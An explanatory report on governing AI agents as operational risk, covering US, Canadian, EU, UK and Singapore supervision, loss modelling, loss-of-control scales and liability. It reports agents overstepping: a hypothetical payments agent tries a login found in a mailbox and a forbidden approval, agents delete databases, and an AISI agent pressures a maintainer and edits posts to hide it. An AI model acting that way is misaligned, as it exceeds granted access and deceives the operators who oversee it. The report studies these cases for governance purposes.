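A bank begins with an inventory, because it can't manage agents it doesn't know about. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, published a framework for its examiners in November 2026. According to *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a guide by the law firm Mayer Brown, the OCC envisages an inventory that links each use of AI to its owner, provider, permissions, deployment status, monitoring and fail-over arrangements. Finding every agent is harder than recording these details, because an employee can start one from a browser and a vendor can add one to software the bank already uses.

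Each agent needs a single named owner who is accountable for it and can switch it off. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker, suggests testing whether a bank can name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call.

The owner then assesses what could go wrong. The OCC judges this by consequences rather than technical sophistication, so a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. The owner also has to write down what the agent may do, in terms somebody can test. For example, a tester can check "pays invoices that match an approved order, to bank details already on file", but "pays suppliers" is too vague.

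The assessment determines which controls a company uses to prevent harmful actions, detect them or limit the damage. Indicators show whether those controls are under strain. A bank might monitor downtime for ordinary software, but National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026) points out that an AI system can take harmful actions while running normally in technical terms. The number of blocked attempts per 1,000 payments is a more useful indicator, although a drop to zero could mean either that the agent has improved or that the log has stopped working.

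When something does go wrong, the bank adds it to its loss records, which also cover near misses.

A second team, independent of the owner, then questions all of this. US bank supervisors call this "effective challenge" and expect the challengers to have expertise, independence and enough standing to force a change. For the payments agent, the second team could submit invoices that the agent can't pay within its rules and see what it does. Finally, internal audit checks whether the owner and the second team did their work properly, without repeating the tests.

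Banks usually review operational risks on a schedule, which is too slow for agents. An agent's behaviour can change when its developer updates the model, or somebody edits its instructions or connects a new tool. Each of these changes should trigger a new review.

### A register entry for the payments agent

A risk register holds the results of the cycle. Here is a complete entry for the hypothetical agent, with invented names and figures.

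| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Supplier payments agent, running on a model rented from an outside developer |
| Permitted use | Pay invoices that match an approved order, to bank details already on file |
| Prohibited | Approve payments, change bank details, use any login but its own |
| Owner | R. Osei, head of supplier payments |
| Risk | The agent sends money that nobody owes or that a person should have approved |
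| Possible causes | Misread invoice, planted text, excess access, uninstructed action |
| Rating before controls | Likelihood high, impact high |
| Preventive controls | The payment system demands a person's approval once a supplier's total for the day passes $5,000. The agent's account can't approve payments. |
| Detective controls | A log the agent can't edit, and a daily comparison of payments with orders and bank statements |
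| Damage limits | Daily cap of $75,000, a 24-hour hold on payments to new suppliers, an off switch, and staff who can pay invoices manually |
| Indicators | Blocked attempts: investigate each one, suspend the agent after three in a week. Corrected payments: alert above 2 per 1,000. Approvals given in under 20 seconds: alert above 10%. |
| Loss record | 12 May: paid a $480 invoice as $4,800. The supplier returned the excess. The payment system now compares each amount with the order. |
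| Near misses | 3 June: tried to approve a $9,000 bill. The system blocked it. |
| Second-team review | 10 June: in 200 tests with unpayable invoices, the agent once tried a login it had found in a shared mailbox. |
| Action | R. Osei removed its access to the mailbox on 11 June. The second team repeated the tests on 14 June and found no further attempts. |
| Rating after controls | Likelihood low, impact medium |
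| Decision | The chief operating officer accepted the remaining risk on 15 June. Review in six months, or after any change to the model, instructions, tools or access. |
| Audit | Due in November: compare a sample of the logs with bank statements |

The approval rule applies to a supplier's daily total because the agent could otherwise split a $9,000 bill into two payments of $4,500. The daily cap is cruder, but it limits a day's losses to $75,000 even if the bank has misjudged how the agent will fail. That limit holds only if the agent can't use another account, which is why the single attempt with a borrowed login was so important.

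The indicator on fast approvals tests the people who review an agent's actions. The OCC warns against reviewers who do little more than click a button, and expects them to have the information, authority and capacity to reject an action. For example, a clerk who must review 400 actions in an eight-hour day has about 72 seconds for each.

### Where an agent's loss fits in the Basel categories

The Basel Committee's capital rules sort operational losses into seven event types. Most agent incidents have an obvious place.

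| Event type | What it covers | Example with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Intentional fraud, theft or evasion of rules that involves an insider | A clerk has the agent pay him for false repairs |
| External fraud | Fraud, theft or hacking by an outsider | Planted text redirects a payment |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Breaches of employment or safety law, and discrimination | A recruitment agent rejects older applicants |
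| Clients, products and business practices | Failure to meet a duty to clients, or a flawed product | A service agent quotes the wrong fee |
| Damage to physical assets | Loss from disasters and similar events | An agent that controls machinery damages a building |
| Business disruption and system failures | Breakdowns of hardware, software or utilities | The agent goes offline and payments stop |
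| Execution, delivery and process management | Mistakes in processing transactions or dealing with suppliers | The agent misreads an invoice and overpays |

An uninstructed action fits none of them well. For example, the agent could approve a $9,000 bill on its own after the bank had already paid it, and the supplier could go bankrupt before returning the money.

The internal fraud category nearly fits, because it includes getting around company policy and has a subcategory for unauthorised activity. But it requires intent and an insider, and the agent is not a member of staff. Recording the incident as fraud would suggest that an employee had stolen the money.

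"System failure" is also misleading, because the payment system correctly carried out a valid request from a valid account.

The remaining category is execution, whose listed examples include misoperation of a model or system. It is probably the best choice, but it groups the event with typing errors, which need a different remedy.

A bank could solve most of this by adding its own labels. It would book the loss under execution and separately record whether an agent was involved and whether anyone had directed it, allowing "unknown" as an answer. Otherwise, losses from agents would be scattered across the seven types and nobody would see the total. An essay by the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) warns that category errors in risk management can compound and create blind spots, as when markets and regulators in the early 2000s treated everything rated AAA as equally safe.

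If the bank did owe the $9,000, it has no loss to record. The OCC's framework covers this case better, because examiners may treat activity outside an agent's approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable.

### The joint guidance from six cyber agencies

Companies outside banking have no supervisor that asks about their risk register. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) released the broadest official guidance for these companies, jointly with the NSA and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sorts the risks into five classes.

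| Risk class | The problem | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent, then changes contracts and approves payments |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure, for instance because it checks permissions only at start-up | An attacker exploits a support agent's outdated permissions and reaches the agents that handle refunds |
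| Behaviour | An agent takes shortcuts, misreads its instructions or deceives people | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | Agents hand unclear subtasks back and forth, then accept each other's invented results as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Several agents handle a payment together, and the logs don't show which one made the mistake |

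The classes overlap. In the PocketOS deletion, the token had too much access (privilege), the hosting company deleted storage without delay (design), and the agent looked for a key outside its task (behaviour). The classes work better as a pre-deployment checklist than as categories for counting incidents.

Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies advise companies to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". For the payments agent, resilience means that staff can still pay suppliers when the agent is off. The 24-hour hold makes a payment reversible, and the daily cap limits the damage. But the hold could cost the bank a discount for prompt payment, and staff need practice to take over at short notice.

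Another recommendation is that the system's designers or operators, never the agent itself, decide which actions need a person's approval. Companies are also advised to expand an agent's access in stages, reduce it after failures, and consider whether they could simplify or abolish a repetitive task instead of giving it to an agent.

The cyber agencies' strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The payments agent's work would hardly qualify. In the same month, the OCC reported that banks "may consider expanding their use" of generative and agentic AI for material financial decisions, as quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The OCC did not recommend this expansion, and it stressed the need for appropriate governance. A bank that wanted to follow the cyber agencies' advice would probably have its agent prepare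 payments and a person release them.

### What still binds an American bank

For 15 years, US banks managed their quantitative models under guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

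SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The payments agent mainly makes payments, so it would have fit this definition poorly anyway. The definition also excludes simple rule-based software, including the kind of agent that the OCC considers potentially riskier than an advanced model.

Several obligations remain:

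- **Safety and soundness.** Supervisors can act against unsafe or unsound practices, whatever technology a bank uses.
- **Other laws.** A bank remains responsible under consumer protection law if its agent misstates a fee.
- **Incident notices.** A separate rule gives a bank 36 hours to notify its federal supervisor once it determines that a computer-security incident has materially disrupted its operations or is reasonably likely to.

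SR 26-2 also tells banks to use their own risk management and governance to choose controls for tools it doesn't cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that agents are therefore not exempt from the general expectations for banks.

SR 26-2 is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, so the exclusion made less difference than it might seem.

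Many banks rent their models, so guidance on outside suppliers also matters. The current guidance dates from 2023, and the agencies proposed a replacement in September 2026. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026), the replacement would let banks accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical, and it would not be enforceable either.

In the meantime, examiners have been asking banks about agents. By June, they wanted banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening, and asked about "kill switches", according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October, they were asking what stops an agent from exceeding its authority and whether the bank can trace the agent's decisions, according to another Reuters report, published by Khaleej Times,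 *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

### The promised request and the OCC's framework

When the three agencies excluded agents in April, they promised a joint request for information on banks' use of AI. The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) said the request would come "in the near future". *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, still described it as planned on 9 July. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by the end of November.

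The FDIC did publish its own request in November, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. The request mentions agentic AI but concerns IT examinations in general. One of its questions is how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from properly controlled experiments.

The OCC went further on 4 November with the framework for examiners, which has 16 components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers, from Tier 4, for tools under human control that expose no customer or financial data, to Tier 1, for systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. The payments agent would probably be in or near Tier 1. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative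 and Agentic Systems* (2026) predicts that examiners will look more closely at payment agents.

Banks should also be able to reconstruct an agent's significant actions, suspend the agent and reverse harmful actions, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026). The log and off switch in the register entry cover the first two. Reversal is less well covered, because only payments to new suppliers are held for 24 hours.

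The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks that know what examiners may ask will probably prepare answers anyway.

### Canada's recommended practices

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, applies its existing guidelines to agents. OSFI's *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July bulletin, lists practices that institutions "can consider". The main ones fall into six areas.

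| Area | Recommended practices |
|---|---|
| Governance | Improve senior managers' understanding of AI, assign owners, limit autonomy, and decide in advance what triggers an intervention |
| Data and decisions | Use approved data sources, keep sensitive data out of public tools, and hold a person accountable for high-impact decisions |
| Software changes | Check AI-written code before it goes live, require approval for high-risk actions, and apply change controls to models and agents |
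| Agents' access | Give each agent its own identity, minimal permissions and short-lived credentials, restrict its tools, and review its logs |
| Cybersecurity | Test for prompt injection, watch for unusual behaviour, and rehearse the response to AI incidents |
| Resilience and suppliers | Test outages, keep manual fallbacks, check whether another supplier could take over, and require suppliers to disclose their use of AI |

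The bulletin links these practices to guidelines on technology and cyber risk, operational resilience and outside suppliers. For AI model risk, it refers Canadian institutions to Guideline E-23, whose revised version takes effect on 1 May 2027. The US has removed agents from the scope of its own model risk guidance.

OSFI also raises the risk that one failure could hit many institutions at once if they depend on the same provider, which no single bank's risk register would show. For example, an update to a widely used model could cause payments agents at 30 banks to make the same mistake on the same morning. Even if each bank had sound controls and a manual fallback, all of them would be getting calls from suppliers at the same time.

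### Incident deadlines under the EU's DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms since January 2025. Unlike the guidance from the US and Canada, it is binding law with fixed deadlines. It doesn't single out agents, but it covers unplanned events that compromise a firm's information systems and harm its data or services, even when no attacker is involved.

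For banks and payment companies, DORA also covers events that harm payment services or payment data, "whether ICT-related or not" (ICT means information and communication technology). So if an agent pays the wrong people, the bank doesn't have to decide whether that was a system failure before considering whether to report it.

Only major incidents require one. In general, the incident must affect critical services and pass at least two thresholds, such as losses above €100,000 or a disruption of more than 24 hours. Malicious access that could lead to data loss can qualify without them. The firm then files three reports:

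1. An initial notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it.
2. An intermediate report within 72 hours of the initial notice.
3. A final report within one month of the latest intermediate report.

If bank staff discover at 9:00 on Monday that their agent has sent hundreds of wrong payments, and they classify the incident as major at 15:00, the initial notice is due by 19:00 that day. If they send it at 19:00, the intermediate report is due by the same time on Thursday. These deadlines are much shorter than the AI Act's usual 15 days for a high-risk system.

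A single $9,000 payment would fall well below the thresholds. But DORA treats smaller incidents as one major incident if they happen at least twice in six months, appear to have the same root cause and together meet the criteria. This rule suits agents because they can repeat a small mistake many times. It works only if the bank's records link the incidents. A bank that files one under "execution" and another under "system failure" could miss the pattern.

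### The UK and Singapore

UK supervisors have relied on existing rules rather than writing separate ones for AI. Under these rules, senior managers are personally accountable for their areas, and banks must be able to keep important services running through severe but plausible disruptions. The Bank of England's principles for model risk, in force since May 2024, also cover AI models, but they apply only to banks that use approved internal models to calculate capital. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the supervisors' approach as "wait and see" and called for stress tests designed around AI. By October, according to Reuters' sources, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing for better recovery plans.

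Singapore has taken a more specific approach. In November 2025, its central bank and financial supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk, explicitly including AI agents, for all financial institutions. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. They would have 12 months to adapt once the guidelines are final.

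### Prudent delay or a gap

American supervisors' decision to leave agents out can look like sensible caution or like a failure to act just as banks were adopting them.

The argument for regulating cautiously is that the old guidance suited statistical models and slowed the careful use of newer ones. The American Bankers Association welcomed the change. Even the opinion article in American Banker, which argues that there is a gap, agrees that the agencies were right to remove a framework that didn't fit. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners already have some tools to make sure these systems operate safely. Detailed rules written in April would also have predated the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and could have missed what those incidents revealed.

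Critics reply that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. SR 11-7 gave each model an owner and an independent validator, but when several agents work together, an error can pass from one to the next with no one responsible for the whole process. Banks also adopted agents without waiting for a replacement. Michael Woodbridge, a cybersecurity partner at the accounting firm Grant Thornton, told Reuters that adoption often outpaces the ability to put controls in place. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies.

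The gap is small legally, because banks' basic duties never lapsed and the guidance wouldn't have been enforceable. It was larger in practice, because for more than six months national banks had no federal document on how examiners would assess an agent. The OCC's framework has largely closed that gap for them, but it doesn't cover banks whose main federal supervisor is the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

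Delay is also prudent only if supervisors use the time to learn and can act on what they find. Examiners have been asking the right questions, but the agencies still don't seem to have issued the joint request that would have gathered evidence openly. Examiners' power to act is also in dispute. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wants the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Those policies cover all kinds of risk, but they matter especially for agents because their supervision currently depends more on examiners' judgement than on written rules.

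## Estimating losses, and whether the method fits loss of control

The register entry for the payments agent rated its remaining risk as low in likelihood and medium in impact. A company that wants to set a budget or a reserve needs to convert those ratings into dollars. Banks have a standard method for this, the loss distribution approach. *Pricing the DeFi Tail* (2026), which applies it to decentralised finance (financial services that run as software on blockchains), divides it into three parts: how often losses occur, how large each one is, and how the two combine into a total for the year. Among other companies, even large corporations, expert judgement is the most popular approach, according to *Informative Risk Measures in the Banking Industry* (2025).

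### Frequency and severity

In the simplest version, a year's loss is the sum of what each incident cost:

annual loss = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

N is the number of incidents in the year, and each X is the cost of one incident. N follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of any given number of events when they happen independently at a steady average rate. That rate, L, is the expected number of incidents in a year. For agents, it depends on how much they run, how often they try to overstep and how many of those attempts the controls stop.

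If the costs don't depend on one another or on N, then:

expected annual loss = L × mean cost

variance of annual loss = L × mean squared cost

Variance measures how widely the total swings from year to year, and its square root, the standard deviation, expresses that swing in dollars. Variation in the cost per incident contributes L × the variance of the cost, and variation in the number of incidents contributes L × the square of the mean cost. These add up to the formula above. Because the formula squares the costs, an incident 200 times as expensive as another adds 40,000 times as much variance.

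Suppose a haulage company's agents cause two incidents a year on average. Most are errors like booking the wrong lorry, which costs $10,000, but occasionally an agent does something like deleting the live order system, which costs $2 million.

| | Ordinary incident | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Share of incidents | 95% | 5% |
| Expected number a year | 1.9 | 0.1 |
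| Expected cost a year | $19,000 | $200,000 |

The mean cost of an incident is $109,500, and the expected annual loss is $219,000. Severe incidents account for about 91% of the expected annual loss, although the chance of at least one in a year is only 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%.

Annual losses are rarely close to the average. In the median year the company loses $20,000, and in a year with one severe incident it loses at least $2 million. The standard deviation is about $633,000, nearly three times the expected loss. The company would need about $4 million to cover its losses in 999 years out of 1,000, because two severe incidents can happen in the same year.

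Real losses come in more than two sizes. *Modeling dependency between operational risk losses and macroeconomic variables* (2026) describes how analysts usually fit a curve that allows for rare, very large losses, then simulate many years on a computer, because in most cases there is no formula for the distribution of the total.

### Little history, and a moving target

Rare incidents account for most of the estimated loss, and they are the ones a company has the least evidence about. The haulage company has a 61% chance of going five years without a severe incident. If it did, an estimate based on its records would put the annual loss at about $20,000, less than a tenth of the true figure. Five years without a severe incident are statistically compatible with any rate up to about 0.6 a year, so the expected cost of severe incidents could be anywhere from nothing to $1.2 million a year.

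Loss data from other kinds of incidents helps only a little. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which develops a way to price insurance for agents, uses losses from cyberattacks and software failures to judge how much an agent's mistake might cost. It does not treat them as direct evidence of how often agents cause claims. Companies could pool their own records, but *Pricing the DeFi Tail* points out that losses from organisations of very different sizes are hard to combine.

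Data on past incidents also goes out of date. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the length of task agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months, and conclude that models based on past claims will always lag behind. An update to an AI model can raise or lower L overnight. GPT-6 Astra, for example, overstepped less than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests but more in AISI's.

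Suppose the haulage company's developer updates the model, and two incidents follow in six months, when the company would have expected one at the old rate. The chance of two or more incidents in that time is 26% if the rate hasn't changed and 59% if it has doubled. Two incidents are therefore weak evidence of a change, and another update may arrive before the company has better evidence.

Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for an AI insurance company, suggest using scores from performance tests in place of missing claims data. This would let insurers price coverage for a new model on its first day. But when tests disagree, as they did for Astra, the price depends heavily on which test the insurer chooses.

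The standard method also treats the number of incidents and their size as unrelated, which can understate losses when an attacker is involved. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) simulated an attack on customer-service agents that made harmful actions more likely, harder to reverse and wider in reach. Multiplying the separate averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure in the simulation was $1,775. The two Federal Reserve researchers stress that the numbers are illustrative and the views their own.

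### One model and a thousand firms

The Poisson distribution assumes that one incident doesn't make another more likely. This is doubtful for agents because so many of them run on the same few models. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains that a faulty update at one provider could affect every business that uses the model at the same moment, without a storm or other outside event. Agents can also fail in the same way without any new fault. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents built on similar models and data may settle on the same strategy without communicating.

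Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of an agent failure that costs $1 million. The table shows their combined losses when the failures are independent, when a tenth of each firm's risk comes from a shared fault, and when all of it does.

| Source of the risk | Expected total loss | Standard deviation | Chance that all 1,000 fail in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own agent | $10 million | $3 million | Practically zero |
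| One-tenth shared | $10 million | $31 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Entirely shared | $10 million | $99 million | 1 in 100 |

Each firm's own risk register would look the same whether failures were independent, partly shared or entirely shared. If failures are independent, a joint reserve of $20 million is enough in more than 99.8% of years. If they are entirely shared, there are no losses in 99 years out of 100, but in the other year the reserve covers only 2% of them. Making just a tenth of the risk common to all firms increases the standard deviation of total losses about tenfold compared with independent failures.

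Nagaraj and Lee found a similar pattern among agents. In their simulation, a single agent needed a reserve of $2,245 to cover recoverable losses at the 99% level. Spreading the risk across 256 independent agents cut this to $153 each. When the 256 agents shared a model, they needed $782 each, about five times as much as the independent agents, and adding more agents would not have closed that gap.

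Backups are also less reliable when agents can fail together. A company might have a second agent check the first one's work, but *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that agents on the same underlying model can fail on the same inputs. Using different models helps, but Nagaraj and Lee show that agents can still fail together if they rely more on one another's judgement under stress.

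It is also unclear what N should be when one model causes harm across many deployments. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether this is one incident or many. An analyst who counts a shared fault as 1,000 incidents will overestimate how often faults occur, but counting it as one means allowing for a cost 1,000 times larger.

### Scales of loss of control

All these examples involve losses that somebody can pay for. People use "loss of control" for events ranging from a deleted database to human extinction, and two organisations have proposed scales to distinguish them.

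Apollo Research's scale measures damage. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which 12 were concrete enough to price. They then distinguished three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in economic damage, which the researchers adapted from a US government threshold for a national-level event.
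- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but people can eventually do so. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects all of humanity, as in the four scenarios that end in extinction.

Stix and colleagues class the Replit deletion as deviation, not loss of control. The haulage company's $2 million loss would be about 700 times too small to qualify. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios would cost around $30 billion, so the scale is of little use for events between today's incidents and a national disaster.

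The scale is meant to reflect both how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop, but the researchers measured both with the same estimate of economic damage. An agent that nobody could shut down would therefore count as a deviation until it had done enough damage, although most people would say its operator had already lost control.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, grades the warning signs instead. Its *AI Loss of Control Risk* tracks seven: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in behaviour. It has five warning levels above normal operation.

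| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation, with no warning signs |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern across deployments |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
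| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

On 6 August 2026, IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* rated the summer incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI as Level 2. IST reasoned that the behaviour had reached real systems and that the cases showed the same sign, unauthorised acquisition of resources.

The rating may be too low. IST found three signs in the case of the AISI agent that pressured a software maintainer, which meets one criterion for Level 4. The agent also edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless, which resembles concealment. But AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and the incidents were not widespread. IST doesn't specify in its summary of the levels whether a case must meet every criterion. The rating also predates the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

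The answer can also depend on whose control is meant. Chin and colleagues argue that one party can be in control of a situation while another has lost it. OpenAI could still shut down its agents once it knew what they were doing, but by then Hugging Face had temporarily lost control of some of its own servers.

### The case for operational-risk treatment

The best argument for managing these events as operational risk is that companies can start now. The method gives each agent an owner, a budget for controls and a record of losses, none of which requires agreement on what loss of control means. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that banks' governance of models, including inventories and independent review, can be applied to agents almost unchanged. Stix and colleagues, who consider potential disasters, reach a compatible view. They recommend limiting where an agent works, what it can reach and what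 it may do, because researchers disagree about which capabilities could lead to disaster, and these same limits would have protected PocketOS.

Another argument is that a company that records and fixes small incidents also prevents large ones, because small incidents are precursors. Stix and colleagues think some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for worse events. The idea comes from workplace safety, where Herbert Heinrich concluded in the 1930s that there were 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, note that his original data are no longer available and that later studies disagree on whether minor and severe accidents have the same causes.

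In *Heinrich Revisited*, Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on 27,466 US mines from 2000 to 2012 by checking whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. Each additional near miss was associated with 8% higher odds of a fatal event. After they adjusted for hours worked, the increase was 2%, still statistically significant. Much of the raw link may come from exposure, because mines where people work more hours have more accidents of every kind. But the adjustment may also remove some of the real effect, so the researchers treat the two figures as upper and lower bounds.

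Near misses and deaths had very different causes. Roof falls accounted for 73% of near misses but only 9% of deaths. Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors, caused 29% of deaths and fewer than 1% of near misses. Part of this gap reflects the reporting rules, which require mines to report an unplanned roof fall even when nobody is hurt. Near misses were therefore a weak sign that a mine was dangerous and a poor guide to the likely causes of death there.

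The study also can't show whether small incidents predict disasters. It recorded only whether a mine had a fatal event in a given year, so a disaster that killed 29 people counted the same as a single death.

In *Triangular fallacy*, Marriott rejects the precursor argument altogether. He argues that minor and major accidents have few causal links, if any, and that work on minor ones draws attention away from the greatest dangers. The mining data don't support a claim that strong, but they do suggest that a company should look for precursors with the same cause as the event it fears. OpenAI had such a precursor in May, when an agent attacked the package store that others later used to get online, and a register full of misread invoices would not have provided that warning.

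### What a price leaves out

The strongest objection is that pricing a loss assumes somebody can make up for it. Nagaraj and Lee argue that a bank's capital works because money can replace lost money, whereas no reserve can recall leaked data or undo an irrevocable action. In their model, only prevention, which makes the action impossible, can bring irreversible harm within limits. That result follows partly from the model's assumption that reviewers can't stop such an action in time. The assumption is more plausible for a deletion that takes nine seconds than for a payment that waits a day for approval.

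The calculation does not work for the most extreme losses. Stix and colleagues value the costliest scenarios at $550 trillion. If the chance of one is one in a million a year, the expected annual loss is $550 million. If it is one in a billion, the expected annual loss is $550,000. A company cannot use loss records to determine which probability is right, and a reserve would be useless because nobody would survive to claim on it.

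A company's calculation also includes only its own losses. *Pricing the DeFi Tail* caps each simulated loss at the largest amount that one organisation in the sector has at risk. The cap makes sense for a firm, which can't lose more than it has, but it leaves out any further damage to others. Suppose a control costs $50,000 a year and prevents $30,000 of expected losses to the company and $200,000 to outsiders. The control is worth having, but a company that counts only its own losses will not buy it. Nagaraj and Lee similarly find that when attacks can spread between firms, each firm spends too little on prevention because others receive part of the benefit.

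These objections count against using a price to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They are much weaker against assigning owners, keeping logs and limiting access, which work whether or not anyone can price the harm. Even Trout and colleagues, who support insurance, think loss of control will require institutions built for the purpose.

A budget for losses may also make breaches seem routine. If a company expects and budgets for two incidents a year, staff may record the second as a loss without investigating it. Even a tolerance that looks strict can make breaches seem routine. Nagaraj and Lee calculate that a limit of one irreversible event per 1,000 sessions would permit 1,000 such events a year at a company that runs a million sessions annually. There is little direct evidence that operational-risk budgets change how staff respond to agents, and people can dismiss warnings without such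 a budget, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June.

A company can reduce this danger by separating errors from breaches, as in the payments agent's register. Its limits allowed a few corrected payments but no attempts to exceed the agent's authority, even if they cost nothing.

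## Who pays: liability and insurance

A company's reserve covers only the losses the company has to bear. When an agent harms an outsider, the victim has to recover the money from someone. Suppose that this time the retailer's stock-ordering agent signs in to the supplier's warehouse system with the password it found and deletes the whole delivery schedule. Nobody told the agent to enter that system. The supplier loses $400,000 in missed orders and repair work. The retailer rents the agent for $40,000 a year from the company that developed the model.

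### What the supplier would have to prove

The supplier could sue the retailer, the developer or both.

| Route | Defendant | What the supplier must prove | Difficulty when nobody instructed the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Retailer | A term in their contract, a breach and the resulting loss | The contract may not mention agents or access to each other's systems |
| Responsibility for one's tools | Retailer | The agent was the retailer's instrument and was doing its work | The retailer can argue that the agent had left its task |
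| Negligence | Retailer or developer | A duty of care, a breach, and foreseeable harm that the breach caused | Perhaps nobody foresaw this decision |
| Product liability | Developer | A defect, damage and a link between them, but no carelessness | One bad run may not prove a defect, and the law may not cover a company's losses |

An employer often has to pay for harm its staff cause at work. An AI agent isn't a legal person and can't be held liable itself, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expects courts to treat it as the deployer's instrument and hold the deployer responsible for what it does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal similarly rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and awarded compensation to a passenger the chatbot had misinformed about refunds. That chatbot was doing its assigned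 job, though, whereas the retailer could argue that its agent wasn't supposed to be in the warehouse system.

Negligence depends on foreseeability. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, and that its user can't always foresee them. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that autonomy weakens the two tests courts have relied on for AI: how far the user controlled the output and how far the developer could foresee the harm.

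This obstacle should shrink as agents' failures become better known. The supplier could argue that anyone who lets an agent search a mailbox full of passwords should expect it to use one. Developers also publish how often their models overstep in tests, which makes it harder for them to call such behaviour unforeseeable. Separately, courts in England and many US states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss.

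The supplier also lacks evidence. It can see that somebody used an employee's login, but the retailer and the developer hold the agent's instructions and logs. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that courts assign liability by reconstructing how the person and the agent divided the planning. The developer could be liable if the agent worked much like an independent contractor, while ordinary product law would apply if it was only a tool. Courts would need good logs to do this, and the paper argues that a developer or deployer that controlled the logging shouldn't benefit from missing records.

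### What the developer's contract leaves to the retailer

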